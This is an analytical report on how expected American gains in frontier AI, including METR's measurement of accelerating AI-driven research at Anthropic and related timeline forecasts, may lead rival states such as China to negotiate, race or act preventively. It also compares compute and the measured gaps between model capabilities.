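# How expected American gains in frontier AI affect whether rival states negotiate or race

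## The contest and the terms used to describe it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of American companies build the best of them, Chinese companies follow some months behind, and many forecasters expect the American companies to make very large gains within the next few years. Other governments can respond by negotiating limits on the technology, racing to catch up, or trying to stop American progress by sabotage or force. Their choice depends in part on how far ahead they expect the United States to be, but specialists disagree about which response a larger expected lead makes more likely.

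### Who builds frontier AI

The strongest American models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) compete near the top. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. The best known Chinese companies are the start-ups Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai (or Zhipu AI), and the e-commerce group Alibaba.

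Model rankings change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, but had slipped to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By late November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 points on that index against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the leading public model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article puts Chinese models up to nine months behind and notes that Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that slightly disadvantaged them.

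The two industries also have somewhat different goals. American developers aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do any cognitive task a human can. In the Brookings podcast discussion *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), the China specialist Kyle Chan described the Chinese as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they take the technology very seriously but mainly want to use it in factories, hospitals and government offices. Chan made the same point in written testimony to a House committee and added that the preference is partly forced, since Chinese companies lack the computing power and capital to compete on scale. DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about reaching AGI, so the difference is one of emphasis.

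### How the companies and governments are connected

In the United States, private companies own the models and private investors pay for most of the work. The federal government buys and tests the models and, since 2026, has been something close to a gatekeeper. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI (now SpaceXAI) have all voluntarily agreed to give the Commerce Department access to unreleased models, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May. The department's testing centre had by then completed more than 40 assessments. Developers often hand over versions with weakened safeguards so that officials can see what a model could do for an attacker, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

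In the autumn, the administration planned to transfer three senior officials from the testing centre to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a one-page accord on voluntary safety standards at the White House, and that President Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The name follows from an executive order of 29 September 2026 that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed humans, but the administration now officially uses "super intelligence" for AI in general,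 so its use of the term does not imply that such systems exist.

American AI developers can defy their government on some matters, but the government can still restrict who uses their products. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. Then, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later, the department exempted "certain trusted partners" for one of the models, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*.

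*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure its rivals, points out that adversaries might believe that companies and the state have close ties even where the ties are loose. It gives the example of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo as evidence of American state power, although a private company had built it.

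Chinese developers are mostly private companies too, but the state has more influence over them. When DeepSeek raised more than $7 billion in June 2026, the national AI investment fund was reportedly the only investor to receive voting rights, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. The deal otherwise protected the founder's control, so it gave the state some influence but fell far short of ownership. Leading staff at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a Bloomberg report, which The Straits Times ran as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The Chinese government also demanded that Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that was founded in China and moved to Singapore.

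In October 2026 China's Commerce Ministry proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*). The draft covers the core technology of very large models trained on sensitive data and of models that rank among the world's top ten. A temporary registration rule for such exports took effect immediately. Both governments are thus coming to treat their companies' models as strategic goods. In July, the American controls were new and China was already moving towards keeping its most capable models closed. MacCarthy (2026) wrote that month, in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, that officials in each country worried the other would use advanced models against their networks.

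### What a lead rests on

A lead, or gap, is how far the best American models are ahead of another country's best, usually measured in the months the follower needs to catch up. It depends above all on compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models. Compute comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centres. Chan expects American spending on this infrastructure to reach a trillion dollars or more in 2027. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, calls compute the most critical input into AI. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he estimates that China will produce only about 2 percent as much compute as American firms in 2026. Chinese executives at a Beijing conference in January put American computing infrastructure at ten to a hundred times the size of their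 own, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and commentators often cite this as a hidden advantage. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that power is of little use without advanced chips to run on it. Cheap electricity helps a company operate less efficient chips, but it does not supply the advanced chips the company lacks.

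The shortage is partly due to export controls, American rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. For years these rules covered hardware but not access to AI models, which made the June order to Anthropic a significant departure. McGuire says that despite the controls, Chinese companies can still buy some American chips legally, rent others through cloud services, smuggle them through third countries, or make their own with American chipmaking technology. The Commerce Department has since tightened the rules on renting, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed new models as a result.

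Whether the controls work depends on the time frame. Chan thinks they are slowing Chinese developers now, but that they have also given the Chinese government a strong reason to build a chip industry that doesn't depend on America. DeepSeek is already moving to chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

### How a follower keeps up

A model's weights are the very large set of numbers that store what it learns in training. A company that sells a closed model keeps the weights private and lets customers send the model questions. With an open-weight model, the company publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and adapt it. David Edelman, Chan's fellow guest on the Brookings podcast, compares a closed model to a restaurant and an open one to a recipe. Chinese developers have generally favoured open weights, while American ones keep their strongest models closed.

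A company can cut off access to a closed model overnight, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can take back an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Everyone, including Americans, can also use advances in open-weight models. MacCarthy lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the legal services firm Harvey among the American companies that use Chinese models.

Progress in closed models can also spread through distillation, in which a follower sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Answers that reveal the stronger model's reasoning are especially useful, so American companies now obscure that reasoning. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models in this way. Several of the leading Chinese companies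 deny that their progress came from distillation. It is hard for outsiders to establish how much of it did, but this affects how durable the American lead is, because a follower that depends on copying will slow down once the leader learns to prevent it.

### How a lead could grow, and what it could become

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. It is the main reason to think a lead of several months might become much larger. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and AI doubles the speed of its research while the follower continues at the old speed. After one year, the leader has made two years' worth of progress and the follower one, so the follower now needs eighteen months to reach the leader's current position. If the better models then speed up research again, the gap widens further. This example assumes that the follower's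 research doesn't speed up and that it copies nothing from the leader, and either assumption could be wrong.

The extreme outcome of this process is what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all other states and keep that position. Imagined routes to it include new weapons, crippling cyberattacks and highly effective influence campaigns. Patell and Guest stress that all of this is very speculative. To dominate a nuclear power, the United States would have to reduce the damage from a retaliatory strike to a level it could accept, which requires meeting several demanding technical conditions at once. One analyst they cite concludes that sole possession of powerful AI would probably not be enough. Patell and Guest worry that foreign governments may fear such an advantage anyway, and in particular that the United States would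 use it to threaten their countries' survival.

### Present and projected leads

Today's gap of some months in frontier AI is a nuisance for China's government, but it leaves the country's army, economy and nuclear weapons much as they were. A projected lead, the lead people expect at a future date, can matter more. A state that expects to be weaker later has reason to act now, while it still has something to bargain or fight with. Waiting is also risky because the stronger side may not keep promises it made when the two were closer to equal. The incentive to act exists even if the present gap is small, and a small gap may strengthen it, since the follower still has most of its options and expects to lose them.

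A projection is a belief, though, and people in the same industry hold different ones. At the January conference in Beijing, Justin Lin, the head of Alibaba's model series, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 percent. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI warned that the gap might be widening. Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist at Tencent, thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years. A government that believed Yao would have much less reason for alarm than one that believed Tang, although both men were looking at the same models. Patell and Guest add that a rival may doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course for one, and whether it would want to use that advantage.

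Americans act on projections too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, favours pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. He first wants democracies to have as large a lead as possible, so that they have room to slow down. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models have repeatedly trailed in tests, but Qian found that many Americans worried that China had a hidden strength that would soon let it surge ahead.

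How much a projected lead matters also depends on whether the contest has an end. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, distinguishes a race that a country can lead from one that it can win. Werbach places the Biden administration and the Chinese leadership roughly in the first camp and the Trump administration, whose AI plan is subtitled "Winning the Race", in the second. A country that falls behind in a race with no finish line suffers for it but can try again, whereas being behind when a race ends could be permanent. A rival that comes to believe the race has an end therefore has far more reason to act early.

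But acting early can mean either negotiating or competing harder. McGuire, writing before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, argues that a wide and fast-growing American lead would push China's government to accept limits on AI, and that it will not bargain seriously while it believes it can catch up. Others expect the same lead to make rivals race harder, hide their work or respond aggressively. Patell and Guest warn of reckless development and of preventive action, the use of force or sabotage now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

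## How fast American AI is expected to improve

The prominent forecasts with the shortest timelines now predict that AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. Much of the recent evidence for them comes from one company, Anthropic. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. A few days later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, used that estimate to forecast dates. Critics reply that AI does far worse on ordinary work than on the tests used to make such forecasts.

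### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which summarizes the resulting report, says the work involved about two and a half full-time people and about fifteen interviews. METR also saw internal surveys, headcount and training compute figures, and test scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Three of the unreleased models had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

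The main public measurement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. If capabilities grow exponentially at a constant rate, the score rises in a straight line, so a steeper line means faster exponential growth. METR found that the line has been 1.9 times as steep since October 2025 as it was before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about two years of its earlier progress in one year.

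METR's overall judgment is close to that figure but has a wider range. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This judgment covers only tasks with clear instructions and results that are easy to check.

Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals in this period, which would make its line steeper without the whole field moving faster. Another is that rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests. In Rodriguez's podcast episode about the assessment, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord also leads to a figure of 1.4. Ord points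 out that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Without the jump, the slope is much less steep.

The starting point may also affect METR's estimate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress in the best models had already sped up by about 90 percent in April 2024, almost exactly when METR's comparison period begins. The industry was therefore already improving quickly during that period. But METR lists Anthropic's unusually slow early growth among the reasons its estimate might be too high.

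### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

A faster pace does not by itself imply recursive self-improvement, because Anthropic could have hired more people, found better data or made a lucky discovery. METR guesses that AI is causing most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

The argument rests partly on ruling out other explanations. METR is confident that Anthropic did not speed up by increasing its training compute faster than before. As Rodriguez explains, hiring or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not easily explain how long it has lasted. The timing also fits, since the acceleration began around the time Anthropic's models became able to write code for hours without help. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and can't yet make the most important contributions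 to training on its own. There were some early signs that it soon might.

Staff reports point the same way but are hard to interpret. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Both figures came from informal polls and interviews. Counting code is more objective but doesn't directly measure productivity. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued that if the new code is as good as the old, standard economic models still imply that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions.

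Controlled studies have found much smaller effects. One by METR (2026) estimated that AI made software developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this estimate was too low, because developers who expected AI to help a lot were reluctant to take part or to submit tasks they might have to do without it.

A separate objection concerns the compute that researchers use for experiments, as opposed to the compute that trains the final model. In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli adopts a simple formula from Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research:

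software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of research labour while experiment compute stays the same, software progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. The pace doubles only if the company also doubles its experiment compute. More productive researchers give a company a good reason to do so, and Tadepalli calculates that counting the extra compute separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. AI still matters, because Anthropic would have had less use for the extra compute without it, but the feedback loop depends on buying more chips and is weaker than the 80 percent figure suggests.

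### What Anthropic redacted

Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public version omits key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR was allowed to disclose that its conclusions depended on redacted material, and it acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

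Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders can still examine only the test scores and not much of the case for AI as the cause. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied to Ord that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic let it publish.

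METR's access was also limited. Anthropic denied a few requests for data and, midway through, dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety work and improving capabilities. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

The assessment did contradict Anthropic on an important point, how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic had set a threshold at which AI would speed up research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and its public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they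 might already have crossed the threshold. METR also said the public report understated the acceleration overall, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* noted. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold.

### From a faster pace to a date

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted for the AI Futures Project when AI would take over AI research, which METR did not do. They first separate AI's contribution from the total change in the speed of progress. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the change, they estimate that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Taking the 80 percent on a multiplicative scale gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74, consistent with their figure.

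The result of 1.7 depends heavily on METR's central numbers for the total acceleration and AI's share of it. The same calculation gives about 1.4 if AI accounts for only half of a doubling, and about 1.3 if Ord is right that the total acceleration is 1.4 and AI's share is still 80 percent. Making software progress 1.7 times as fast requires a larger gain in researchers' productivity. In Greenblatt's formula, they have to become about 2.6 times as productive if experiment compute stays fixed.

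Lifland and colleagues use the estimate to forecast a superhuman AI researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They apply several methods:

| Method | How it works | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extends the recent rise in AI's skill at choosing worthwhile experiments in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on the treatment of uncertainty |
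| Labour uplift | Extends the productivity gains that staff report, assuming exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Extends Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Extends the growing research benefit from each additional ECI point | July or December 2027, depending on when the speed-up began |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Assumes that software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
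| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps only those simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times in November 2026 | Median of February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date because it includes the feedback loop in which automation speeds up the research that leads to more automation. Most of the simple methods extend a trend and leave this out. The date moved later when the forecasters also required the simulated futures to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, because the model normally takes less than six months to go from 1.2 to 1.7.

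The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because several use the same company's data, two rely on what its staff say about their own productivity, and the filtered model starts from METR's estimate. An error in that estimate or a bias in the surveys would move many of the dates together. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain mistakes, though they thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

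The authors expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65 percent chance, depending on the author, that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Under even their most aggressive model, the chance of AI speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 had been less than 4 percent. They have looked for the cause of the error without reaching a firm conclusion, so their new, more confident short-term forecast relies partly on a model that was recently far off.

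### How the group's forecasts have moved

The group's timelines lengthened and then shortened. When it published *AI 2027* in April 2025, its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave 2028 as his median date for an intelligence explosion, and other contributors expected it later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, so the year in the title was never the group's central estimate. By the turn of the year, Kokotajlo's median for an earlier milestone, the automated coder, had slipped to late 2029, and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. An automated coder is an AI so good that a leading company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

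The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) brought these dates forward to mid-2028 and mid-2030. The main evidence was METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long a human would need for them. Kokotajlo now estimated that the horizon was doubling every four months rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo had also assumed that an automated coder would have to complete three-year tasks 80 percent of the time, but reduced this to one-year tasks after seeing how well Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 performed. A good part of the change in dates therefore came from a lower estimate of the ability the milestone requires.

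By August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). They now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, a gain of 1 over working without AI, and that the gain was doubling every five months. An automated coder would require an uplift of about 20, or a gain of 19. Reaching that would take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. Kokotajlo's overall forecast was earlier because it also drew on other methods.

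In August, Lifland's 80 percent range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Less than three months later, Lifland joined the others in expecting a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone than an automated coder, during 2027. Moving a forecast by more than two years so quickly is reasonable if the METR assessment was as informative as the forecasters believe. It also means another surprising report could move the date a long way again.

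Comparisons with *AI 2027* have been equally unstable. In April the group judged that reality was moving about 65 percent as fast as the scenario, and in August 70–90 percent. In November it judged that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario. The results depend heavily on what is compared. A discussion on the blog Second Thoughts cites the group's earlier estimate that uplift had reached only 17 percent of the predicted level, and notes that the overall score mostly reflected measures such as test results and data centre construction. A reply there says that the leading companies' revenue has since exceeded the scenario's projections.

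### Evidence from inside OpenAI and Google

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that forecasters have relied too much on tests. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their models complete tasks that their own staff give them. Naam finds that Google's models can complete tasks of about nine minutes with an 80 percent success rate, and OpenAI's can complete tasks of about sixteen minutes at the same rate. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on test scores are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

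Part of the difference arises because test designers need tasks that a computer can grade, while real work often lacks a clear right answer. METR's time horizon is also based on how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and a specialist who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. If the full tenfold correction applies at OpenAI, a 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* similarly estimates a two- or threefold difference between METR's tasks and randomly chosen work at AI companies, and does not find it growing quickly.

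Even a large gap would close soon if abilities kept doubling every few months. Naam acknowledges that a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. At one doubling every four months, that would take a little over two years. Naam's more important claim is therefore that AI is also improving much more slowly at real work. At OpenAI, the length of the tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time grew far less between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. This slower growth is a better argument against forecasts of 2027 than the size of the gap, although the evidence covers only a few months at one company.

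Naam's data and METR's conclusion are also partly compatible, because Naam looks at what AI can finish reliably by itself, while METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI that helps people. One Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues could now give Claude ten ideas at a time and see which worked. An assistant that fails often can be very useful for this if its failures do little harm and are easy to spot. A superhuman AI researcher would need to be much more dependable, so Naam's figures are stronger evidence against the AI Futures Project's dates than against METR's estimate of the present pace.

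Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's measurement but finds it less newsworthy, having already expected something similar. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's own documents had put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more six weeks earlier. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong, progress could meet a bottleneck, or the results could matter less than expected. This view is much closer to the AI Futures Project's than to Naam's. It differs from the AI Futures Project's mainly in treating 2027 as a serious possibility without committing to it as the likely date.

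### Evidence that could change these views

Greenblatt is one of the few participants who said in advance what would change their minds. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive across all their work, but said that believing it would mean radically shorter forecasts. After METR's assessment, Greenblatt admitted being seriously wrong about the pace in 2026 and moved towards expecting superintelligence within one or two years.

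If Ord is right about a one-off jump, Anthropic's next models should fall back towards the older trend, and METR's estimate should fall with them. A shortage of data or experiment compute would also count against the short forecasts. METR saw no important bottleneck in the next twelve months but was not confident about this. According to Anthropic, in early 2026 Claude did almost none of the company's research from start to finish, and by August it did about a quarter, under human supervision. If that share stops rising, the AI Futures Project should move its forecast dates later.

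Naam would have to see the internal data improve as quickly as the test results. Going from sixteen-minute tasks to eight-hour ones takes about five doublings, so at the pace Kokotajlo assumed in April, OpenAI's models should complete eight-hour tasks 80 percent of the time by the middle of 2028. Anthropic could help both sides by releasing more of what METR saw. Naam asks the company to match OpenAI's openness, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full report.

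### What the forecasts assume

The AI Futures Project's August dates apply if companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible, and its November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Amodei called for slower development in September 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. Someone could accept the forecast's reasoning and still expect later dates if they think companies or the government will choose to slow down.

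The forecasts also concern only a few companies. METR studied only Anthropic, and its result of 1.4 for all developers is a reason not to apply the larger figure to American AI in general. OpenAI aims to have an AI system that can advance AI research by March 2028. These dates don't indicate when the American government could use the systems for military or diplomatic purposes, which would depend on access, testing and political decisions that the models leave out. They also don't show how far ahead the United States would be. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model's weights.

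## Whether faster American progress becomes a larger lead

If American developers improve their models twice as fast, they will increase their lead over China only if Chinese developers do not speed up as well. Chinese developers have kept up fairly well so far, even though American companies have far more compute. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones, which is close to the average since 2023. This is partly because Chinese developers learn from American models and do much of their work on American chips. By one estimate, they would be about twice as far behind if they could not follow American work.

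### How analysts measure the gap

Analysts usually measure the American lead by scoring models on many tests and finding how long ago an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, American developers have built every leading model since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, got a similar figure when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It used a method from educational testing in which every model has an ability θ and every task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

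p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI fitted these numbers to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, with equal weight for hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

DeepSeek's own report put V4 level with American models that were only two months old. DeepSeek's and CAISI's results can both be accurate, because they chose different tests. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4 scored 97 percent and the best American model, GPT-5.5, scored 100. On an unpublished CAISI test of translating code between programming languages, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen, so hidden tests are better evidence of general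 ability. CAISI also committed to its tests before it knew the results.

CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says the agency probably has a political agenda, and notes that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap while Artificial Analysis's index showed a fairly steady one. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the gap was narrowing, with the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV. The two government testers roughly agree on the size of the gap but disagree on whether it was growing or shrinking.

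### Why some measures show almost no gap

Analysts who express the gap as a percentage report much smaller figures. Fortune (2026) reported that a Stanford study concluded China appeared to have "nearly erased" the American lead. The study measured the gap at 2.7 percent on a ranking by Arena, where users choose the better of two answers. According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 in March 2026 and the leading Chinese model scored 1,464.

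That percentage has little meaning because the zero point of such a scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would shrink in percentage terms even if users' preferences stayed the same. The 39-point difference is more informative. On the usual scale for such ratings, it means that users would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. This advantage is slight, but ordinary users often ask questions that both models can answer well, and the models may differ much more on hard tasks. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4, so its odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high.

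Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3 percent on another set of tests, LiveBench, after DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model in September. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4, and that the gap had been 15 percent earlier in the year. But Artificial Analysis's late-November scores, 65 for the leading American model and 47 for the leading Chinese one, give a gap of 28 percent. Newer American models and a change in Artificial Analysis's method explain part of the difference. The rest arises because the size of a percentage gap depends on the difficulty of the test. Such a gap can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores on that test are rising.

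How large the American lead appears also depends on when it is measured. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out seven days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Anthropic's Fable 5. Its scores at release suggested that China had caught up, but two months later its ranking had slipped because American companies had released better models. An average over several years smooths out such swings but is slow to reflect a real change.

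Even careful scores have wide margins of error. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, a likely range of 148 to 159 points, and GPT-5.5, from the same week, 155 to 166. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones on the same index by an average of 8 points, or four months, since January. An error of several points therefore amounts to a few months, so the difference between a six-month and an eight-month estimate means very little.

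Nearly all these measures probably understate the lead, because they date models by public release. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often wait months before releasing their most capable models, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds about two months to the American lead, although that number is one writer's judgment.

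### How much more compute American companies have

Estimates of the American advantage in compute range from about 7-fold to about 50-fold, largely because they count different things. The highest figure compares production. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that researches careers and global problems, says the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, which matches McGuire's estimate of 2 percent.

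Chinese companies also buy, rent and smuggle foreign chips, so they have far more compute than China makes. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang puts total American capacity at roughly seven times China's. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that China has the equivalent of 4.6 million Nvidia H100 chips and will have 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. About 65 percent of the 2027 total would come from chips designed in the United States.

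Nobody knows these totals precisely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two earlier estimates, one of 2.7 million H100-equivalents from counting chips and one of 2.8 million from adding up the work that Chinese AI services need to do. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second estimate assumes that 20 percent of China's chips are working at any moment. Assuming 10 percent would raise it to 5.6 million, and assuming 30 percent would lower it to 1.9 million. ChinaTalk also defines an H100-equivalent by a chip's peak calculations per second, which leaves out how much memory a chip has and how well thousands of chips work together.

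For frontier models, the ratio between the leading developers matters most. IFP puts it at about 16 to 1, including the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. This can be higher than the national ratio because compute helps most when one project controls a lot of it, as the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains. When the group wrote that article, Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek had barely 1 percent. China could therefore narrow the gap without any new chips if its government combined the compute of several companies.

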